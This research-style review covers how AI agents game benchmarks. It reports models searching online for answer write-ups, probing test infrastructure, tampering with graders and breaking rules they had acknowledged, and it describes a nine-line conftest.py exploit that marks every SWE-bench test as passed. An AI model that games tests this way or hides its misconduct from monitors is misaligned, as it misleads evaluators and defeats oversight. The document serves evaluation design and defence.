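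Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem with tests that stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In one transcript, a model treated the stated preference as a trap and followed the developer instead. In another, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. A third model sided with users because it expected that to earn the reward, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users. This is one reason the researchers taught the models their beliefs through training, which gave the models no suspicious instruction to react to.

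Opposite effects could cancel out in an average. Suppose documents about a benchmark raise the gaming rate from 10% to 20% on tasks that look like ordinary work, and lower it from 10% to 0% on tasks that look like tests of honesty. If half the tasks are of each type, the overall rate stays at 10%, and a researcher who looked only at that rate would conclude that the documents had no effect.

Knowledge of a benchmark can also change how models game it. The ExploitGym agents held back the flags they had computed because the paper had led them to expect a judge, then spent days trying to get around the judge. Counting only submitted cheats would have wrongly suggested that the paper reduced gaming.

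### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies a model's knowledge of a particular benchmark while holding its general tendency to cheat constant. That would require at least two copies of a model, trained identically except that only one copy's pretraining data includes the benchmark's paper, code and documentation. Each copy would attempt the same tasks in two environments, one with the shortcut available and one with it blocked.

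An invented benchmark would be best, because a real one has left too many traces on the web to remove. The documents about it should describe, in many different wordings, the grader and the location of the answers, since Berglund and colleagues found that repeating the same sentences did not enable a model to act on a fact. They should not mention whether other models cheat or whether cheating is acceptable, because Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such remarks alone could change behaviour. The other copy should be trained on an equal amount of text about an unrelated benchmark.

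Suppose the experiment produced these results:

| Pretraining data | Gamed the test, shortcut open | Tried to, shortcut closed |
|---|---|---|
| With the benchmark's documents | 30% | 28% |
| Without them | 12% | 5% |

General knowledge and exploration could explain the 12% gaming rate in the bottom row, and the documents would account for the other 18 points. The right-hand column would help show how the documents had this effect. If the informed copy kept trying to use a closed shortcut that nothing in the environment pointed to, it must have been acting on something it remembered. If both copies gamed the open test equally often, the documents would have made no difference on these tasks, even if the model could recite them.

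Højmark and colleagues' use of opposite beliefs suggests an improvement. One copy could read that the benchmark keeps its expected answers in a folder called `ref`, and the other that it keeps them in `cache`. If each copy looked first in the folder it had read about, it would be hard to dispute that what it read guided its search, because neither a general increase in willingness to cheat nor ordinary exploration would produce that pattern.

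The researchers would need to repeat the comparison before and after reinforcement learning, because the effect of a belief may grow with training, as it did in o3. They should include some environments that reward gaming and some that do not. They could also remove the benchmark's name and familiar layout from the tasks to test whether a model has to recognise the benchmark before it can use what it has read.

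Two training runs can turn out differently by chance, so testing one pair of models would not be enough, even with thousands of test runs. Jose and Stastny compared how badly their models behaved across five training runs without the documents and four with them. There are 126 ways to split nine runs into groups of five and four, so even a perfect separation between the groups gives a p-value of 1/126, or about 0.008. With fewer runs, chance would be harder to rule out.

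Pretraining several copies of a frontier model for this purpose would be extremely expensive. Researchers could use small models, but these may be too weak to find or exploit the shortcut. They could also add the documents in a short extra stage of training, as Hu and colleagues did, but that gives the benchmark far more prominence than ordinary pretraining would. Mixing in much more unrelated text would bring the experiment closer to ordinary pretraining. A company about to pretrain a new model anyway could invent several benchmarks, insert documents about a random subset of them, and compare the model's behaviour on those benchmarks with its behaviour on the rest.

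## Effects on scores and the measures test designers take

Testers have to decide how to score runs in which a model games the test, and their decision can change a result more than ordinary measurement error does.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR sums up a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

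chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 10 hours and *b* = 1, a model would complete about 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

According to Transformer, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model cheated so often that METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

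| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. For comparison, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

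Each way of scoring cheating runs can misstate how often a model would succeed without cheating. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the shortcut had been closed, each of the four cheating runs could have passed or failed, so the rate could have been anywhere from 30% to 70%.

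Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because models sometimes cheat on tasks they could solve honestly. The score also depends on how well testers detect cheating, because every cheat they miss still counts as a success.

Dropping the runs means assuming that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which overestimates its ability if it cheats mainly when stuck. For Sol, dropping them also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

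Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for finding the answer or fooling the grader. It also produces a time horizon of nearly seven working weeks, which is mostly extrapolation because the tasks take at most about a day.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so its judgment depends partly on how well OpenAI checked those scores for cheating.

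A tester can do better by closing the shortcut and rerunning the task, as Anthropic did for some of its BrowseComp answers. But this takes more work, and the tester has to find the shortcut first.

In November 2026, METR added tasks that take people much longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but they give an agent more time to find a shortcut. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

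### Passing and solving on Cybench

Cheating also inflates simpler scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty hacking tasks from Cybench. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention cheating, and the agents could search and read the web.

The researchers checked every log for two kinds of cheating. In one, the agent looked online for a published solution. In the other, it searched its own working environment for the flag instead of attacking the target. The baseline results were:

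- pass rate = 210 passes / 506 runs = 41.5%
- solve rate = 132 passes without cheating / 506 runs = 26.1%
- share of passes that involved cheating = 78 / 210 = 37.1%

Agents tried to cheat in 167 runs (33.0%) and still failed the task in 89 of them. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but solved only two without cheating.

Five tasks accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes, and no model solved any of them legitimately under the baseline prompt. This fits Gui's finding that agents look for answers mostly on the hardest problems. On another task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get around a server's access rules. It then found an online write-up with the missing trick, an extra slash in the web address.

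The solve rate counts cheated passes as failures, and a run counts as cheated if the model searches for a challenge's write-up, even if the search returns nothing. Some of the 78 cheated passes may therefore not have depended on cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the baseline prompt, but only eight without cheating. When instructed not to cheat, it passed 20, all without cheating, so its baseline solve rate had badly understated what it could do.

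The solve rate can also overstate a model's ability. The challenges come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and many have published write-ups. A model that learned a solution in pretraining would not need to search for it, so its log would show nothing suspicious.

The baseline searches were arguably not all cheating, since the agents had search tools and no rule against using them to find solutions, but passes that relied on those searches were still poor evidence of hacking skill.

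### Why earlier audits found much less

Two earlier audits of Cybench reported far lower rates. CAISI found a successful cheat in 0.3% of its logs and called this a lower bound. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, an April 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%).

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI divided by all runs. On that basis, the Kouremetis figure is 15.4% (78 of 506), about 50 times CAISI's rate. Stein, Brown and colleagues divided by successful runs, so their 3.4% should be compared with the Kouremetis figure of 37.1%, which is about 11 times as high.

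Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in definition. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search aimed at a particular challenge, while the April study counted only confirmed use of a write-up. But CAISI also treated guessing a flag as an attempt to cheat, which Kouremetis and colleagues did not. According to CAISI, all 14 models in that analysis tried guessing on at least one task, and no guess succeeded.

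Differences in tools and models probably matter more. The agents in the newer study had dedicated search tools, while CAISI's agents had to reach the web through a command line or Python. CAISI's logs also came from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The medium-difficulty tasks in the newer study may also have been more tempting than a mix of easy and hard ones.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that earlier evaluators' default instructions may have suppressed cheating. That doesn't seem to explain CAISI's low rate, because CAISI says in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts did not tell models not to look up flags or walkthroughs.

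Cheating rates also differ between benchmarks. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a named software flaw, CAISI found successful cheating in 4.8% of logs. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to use the flaw to crash a server, but flooded it with endless random data instead. Several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so the benchmark's design contributed.

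Cheating can also distort rankings. CAISI's *Background* notes that a benchmark with loopholes penalises models that keep to the intent of their instructions.

### Keeping answers out of training data

Test designers try to keep models from learning the answers in advance. The easiest method is to include a canary string in the benchmark, but this works only if developers use the string to filter their training data and every copy of the benchmark keeps it. Several models can recite the BIG-bench canary, and people have removed the canaries from some uploaded copies of other benchmarks.

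Encryption keeps readable answers out of web scrapes without relying on developers to filter them. It offers less protection against an agent that can find the key, as the BrowseComp case showed. Keeping the answers private is safer, and a designer can also keep the questions private, as Gray Swan does. But a company that runs its own model on a private test can still see the questions, unless the tester makes other arrangements. Hiding the answers also doesn't change what a model knows about how tests are graded.

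Freshly written tasks avoid the need for permanent secrecy. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, present ArxivRoll, which makes a new test every six months from recent papers on arXiv. A program turns passages into three kinds of multiple-choice question:

- put shuffled sentences back in order
- choose the sentences that fill the gaps in a passage
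- choose the text that comes next

Each test stays private until the evaluation. The researchers then mark it as expired and publish it so that others can check the results. They compare this to a one-time pad, an encryption method that uses each key only once.

ArxivRoll also estimates how far public benchmarks overstate a model's ability. For one pair of tests in the same field, the core of the calculation is

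gap = 2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 60% on the private one has a gap of 2 × 20 / 140, or about 0.29. A weaker model with scores of 60% and 40% has a gap of 0.40, although the difference is still 20 points.

Contamination is only one possible reason for a model to score lower on a private test than on a public one. Putting sentences from a mathematics paper in order requires different skills from solving a mathematics problem, so a model might do worse on the private test without having seen the public one. Liang and colleagues warn that gaps are not comparable when both the models and the benchmarks differ. Comparing models on the same pairs of tests is more informative than treating any single gap as a measure of cheating.

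The tests seem fairly stable. The researchers generated one test 32 times from the same papers, and the standard deviation of Llama 3 8B's scores was below one percentage point. The correlation between the tests' rankings and those from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, was between 0.61 and 0.76.

Fresh questions don't help if an agent can look up the answers during the test. With web access, an agent could find the paper behind an ArxivRoll question and read the original passage. Hacking competitions have a similar problem once players publish their solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues discuss CTFusion, a benchmark built on the argument that only live, unreleased challenges offer a lasting solution.

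### Blocking access to answers and graders

Designers can also block shortcuts that a model already knows. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, but in hacking tests it lets agents install packages and visit approved websites.

The difference reflects the agents' legitimate needs. CAISI found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, but in hacking tasks they also consulted documentation and a database of factored numbers. Blocking those sites could make a capable agent look weaker than it is in ordinary use.

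For coding tasks built from real projects, designers also need to remove later commits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that IQuest-Coder-V1, which had an advertised score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project history. If all those answers counted as failures, its score would be about 61%.

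A designer can protect the grader by separating it from the agent's environment. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tasks with two scorers. The agent can read one in its workspace and, in some tasks, edit it. The other runs in an isolated container and recalculates the result on data the agent could never access. Tampering with the visible scorer cannot change the second result, and a large difference between the two scores suggests gaming.

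Many benchmarks have a weaker separation. SWE-bench restores the task's test files before grading, which defeats an agent that only edits those tests. CAISI found that such edits never succeeded. However, SWE-bench leaves other files in place, and Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, exploited this.

### The Berkeley audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find ways of cheating on a benchmark. It first examines how the benchmark runs and which data the grader relies on. It then looks for eight known types of flaw, such as answers that the agent being tested can access. Finally, it writes and tests an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

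On SWE-bench Verified, the exploit needed only a nine-line `conftest.py`. SWE-bench did not remove this new file when it restored the tests, and pytest loaded it automatically. The file then marked every test as passed before the grader read the results.

BenchJack found a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the audit and reached near-perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. It reported 219 flaws. Many affected only one task, but running the agent and grader in a shared environment could open every task to exploitation at once.

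These scores show that the benchmarks can be exploited, but they don't measure how often models cheat. The researchers told BenchJack to find exploits and let it study each benchmark's code, although the finished exploits could use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. The audit does suggest that detailed knowledge of a benchmark could help a model exploit it. For example, a model that recalled how SWE-bench restores its files could use that knowledge to place its exploit in a new file.

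*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a lower estimate, finding that frontier models could hack 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks under realistic constraints.

Both groups also tried to repair benchmarks by having one agent attack them and another patch the flaws. In the Berkeley audit, one round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to basic design choices, such as running the agent and grader in the same process.

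Three rounds of repairs reduced the share of hackable tasks below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks. The share reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, where BenchJack could not find another exploit, though some may remain. In the other study, repairs removed the known attacks on the easiest level of KernelBench. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate of documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%.

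### Telling models not to cheat

Adding an instruction takes almost no work, while changing a benchmark's design can take a lot. In the Cybench study, the standard instruction told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and prohibited searching online for the solution or reading the flag from the test infrastructure. The severe version listed prohibited actions in more detail, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

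| Result | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with attempted cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Web-search cheating | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Infrastructure probing | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The standard column leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of those runs without doing anything. A single run can contain both kinds of cheating.

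The solve rate rose because agents solved many tasks without cheating that they had previously passed by cheating. The overall pass rate barely changed under the standard instruction and fell to 36.6% under the severe one. Apparently, agents could have solved many of the tasks without cheating.

Some models appeared to cheat more with an instruction than without one. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on seven tasks without an instruction and 16 with the standard one, but on none with the severe one. Passes obtained by cheating rose from one to two for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the standard instruction, and from none to two for Qwen3 Coder Next under the severe one. According to a blog version of the study by Kouremetis (2026), also titled *Every Model Cheats*, the instructions backfired for four models.

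The full paper is rightly more cautious. Each model attempted each task only once under each prompt, and chance alone could change its result by about four tasks out of 23. The increase for Gemini 3 Flash was larger, but those sessions were unusually long, and the result was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The evidence that agents moved from web search to probing the infrastructure is also mixed. Web searches fell by 84%, so probing made up a much larger share of the remaining cheating, but the number of probing cases rose only from 15 to 20. However, seven models that did no probing at baseline began to probe under the severe instruction, which suggests that some agents changed method.

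The instructions may have suggested the shortcut to the agents. The severe version named possible hiding places, including `/flag`, `solution.sh` and `task.yaml`, so an agent that had not thought of looking there could get the idea from the rule against it. Testing a version that prohibits infrastructure access without naming any files would help settle this.

The researchers found seven cases under the severe instruction in which agents broke rules they had acknowledged. In one, Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote that it should not read a solution it had found. About 80 messages later, after failing to solve the problem, it opened the solution and used the answer.

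The severe instruction warned agents that the evaluation was monitored, so they may have behaved better because they expected cheating to be caught. Its result may not predict what they would do without that warning. The standard instruction did not mention monitoring, but it still reduced cheating substantially.

Rules can be too broad or too weak. CAISI's earlier CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the files they were given, although human researchers would often download the target's source code. The revised rule allows this but bans looking up exploits or detailed analyses. Under another new rule, crashing the server in some other way counts as failure.

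### Training models not to cheat

Developers can also train a model to respect a task's intent. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat. Cheating rates vary widely in Gray Swan's comparison, so training can plausibly reduce cheating a great deal, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from other differences between the models.

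A benchmark designer cannot control that training and must expect some models from developers who have put less effort into it. Restricting access works on all models. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a separate benchmark by Thaman in which securing the environment reduced successful exploits by 87.7%.

A low cheating rate could also mean that a model has become better at avoiding detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was overt, because OpenAI had been able to find and report it. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. Ruling that out would require more access to the company's internal systems than a normal pre-release test provides.

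### Reviewing transcripts

Transcript review can catch cheating that the other measures fail to prevent. Automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

CAISI gives several AI reviewers the transcript, the original score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence that cheating occurred from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases that average at least 5. People then check the successful cheats. Showing reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable, particularly on hacking tasks, where a legitimate attack can look like cheating.

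Kouremetis and colleagues also started with an AI reviewer, but found it missed evidence in transcripts longer than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands and web queries, had the AI reviewer look again where the two disagreed, and sent unresolved cases to a person. The program alone would have raised many false alarms. For instance, `cat /flag` is cheating if an agent runs it in its own environment, but may be part of a legitimate attack if the agent sends it to the target.

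Even a careful review can find only what the transcript records. A remembered answer may leave no trace, and models do not always write down their reasons. An AI reviewer may also make errors, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the Hugging Face investigation.

Wang and colleagues object that review catches cheating only after someone has paid for the run. That is a good reason to audit a benchmark beforehand, but review is still needed because a new model may find a loophole the auditors missed. Testers can also build review into the score, as ExploitGym's creators did with their judge.

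### Publishing or withholding the methods

Reviewers need to see a benchmark's tasks, intended solutions, grader and transcripts, but publishing them could expose them to the models under test.

The main argument for publishing logs and transcripts is that outsiders can find mistakes. Because SWE-bench makes its submitted logs public, other researchers could check how the history leak had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents were online. Without the transcripts, people would have compared the scores without knowing that the test conditions were quite different.

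Liang and colleagues make a similar criticism of private benchmarks. If one organisation keeps the questions private, outsiders can't reproduce the scores or see how the organisation produced them. A private test can have faulty questions or a weak grader for years without anyone outside noticing. Such problems easily survive even in a public test, as the flaws OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified show.

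The argument for withholding material is that, once published, it eventually reaches the models. Developers may train on it, and an agent can read it during the test, as the ExploitGym agents did. Publishing an audit adds to the problem. The explanation of the `conftest.py` exploit helps designers repair SWE-bench, but it also gives future models a working method for attacking any similar unrepaired grader.

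Keeping a benchmark's code secret does little to stop a model from exploiting what it knows about grading in general. A model can try exiting early or adding a `conftest.py` without having read about the benchmark, and hiding the code mainly makes it harder for outsiders to notice that these tricks work.

Designers can instead test whether a grader stays secure when its code is public. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) starts with a grader that is separate from the agent, then lets an attacking agent read the grader's code but not change it. Another agent repairs each hole the attacker finds, and the attacker tries again. If the attacker can no longer find holes, publishing the code should carry much less risk, though a stronger attacker might still find one.

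The case for withholding answers is stronger than the case for withholding grading code, because designers can repair published code but can't make a published answer secret again. CAISI suggests sharing solutions only on request and publishing transcripts for only a representative subset of tasks. ArxivRoll publishes each test only after it has finished using it. Outsiders can then check old results, but they have to trust the organisers while a test is in use.
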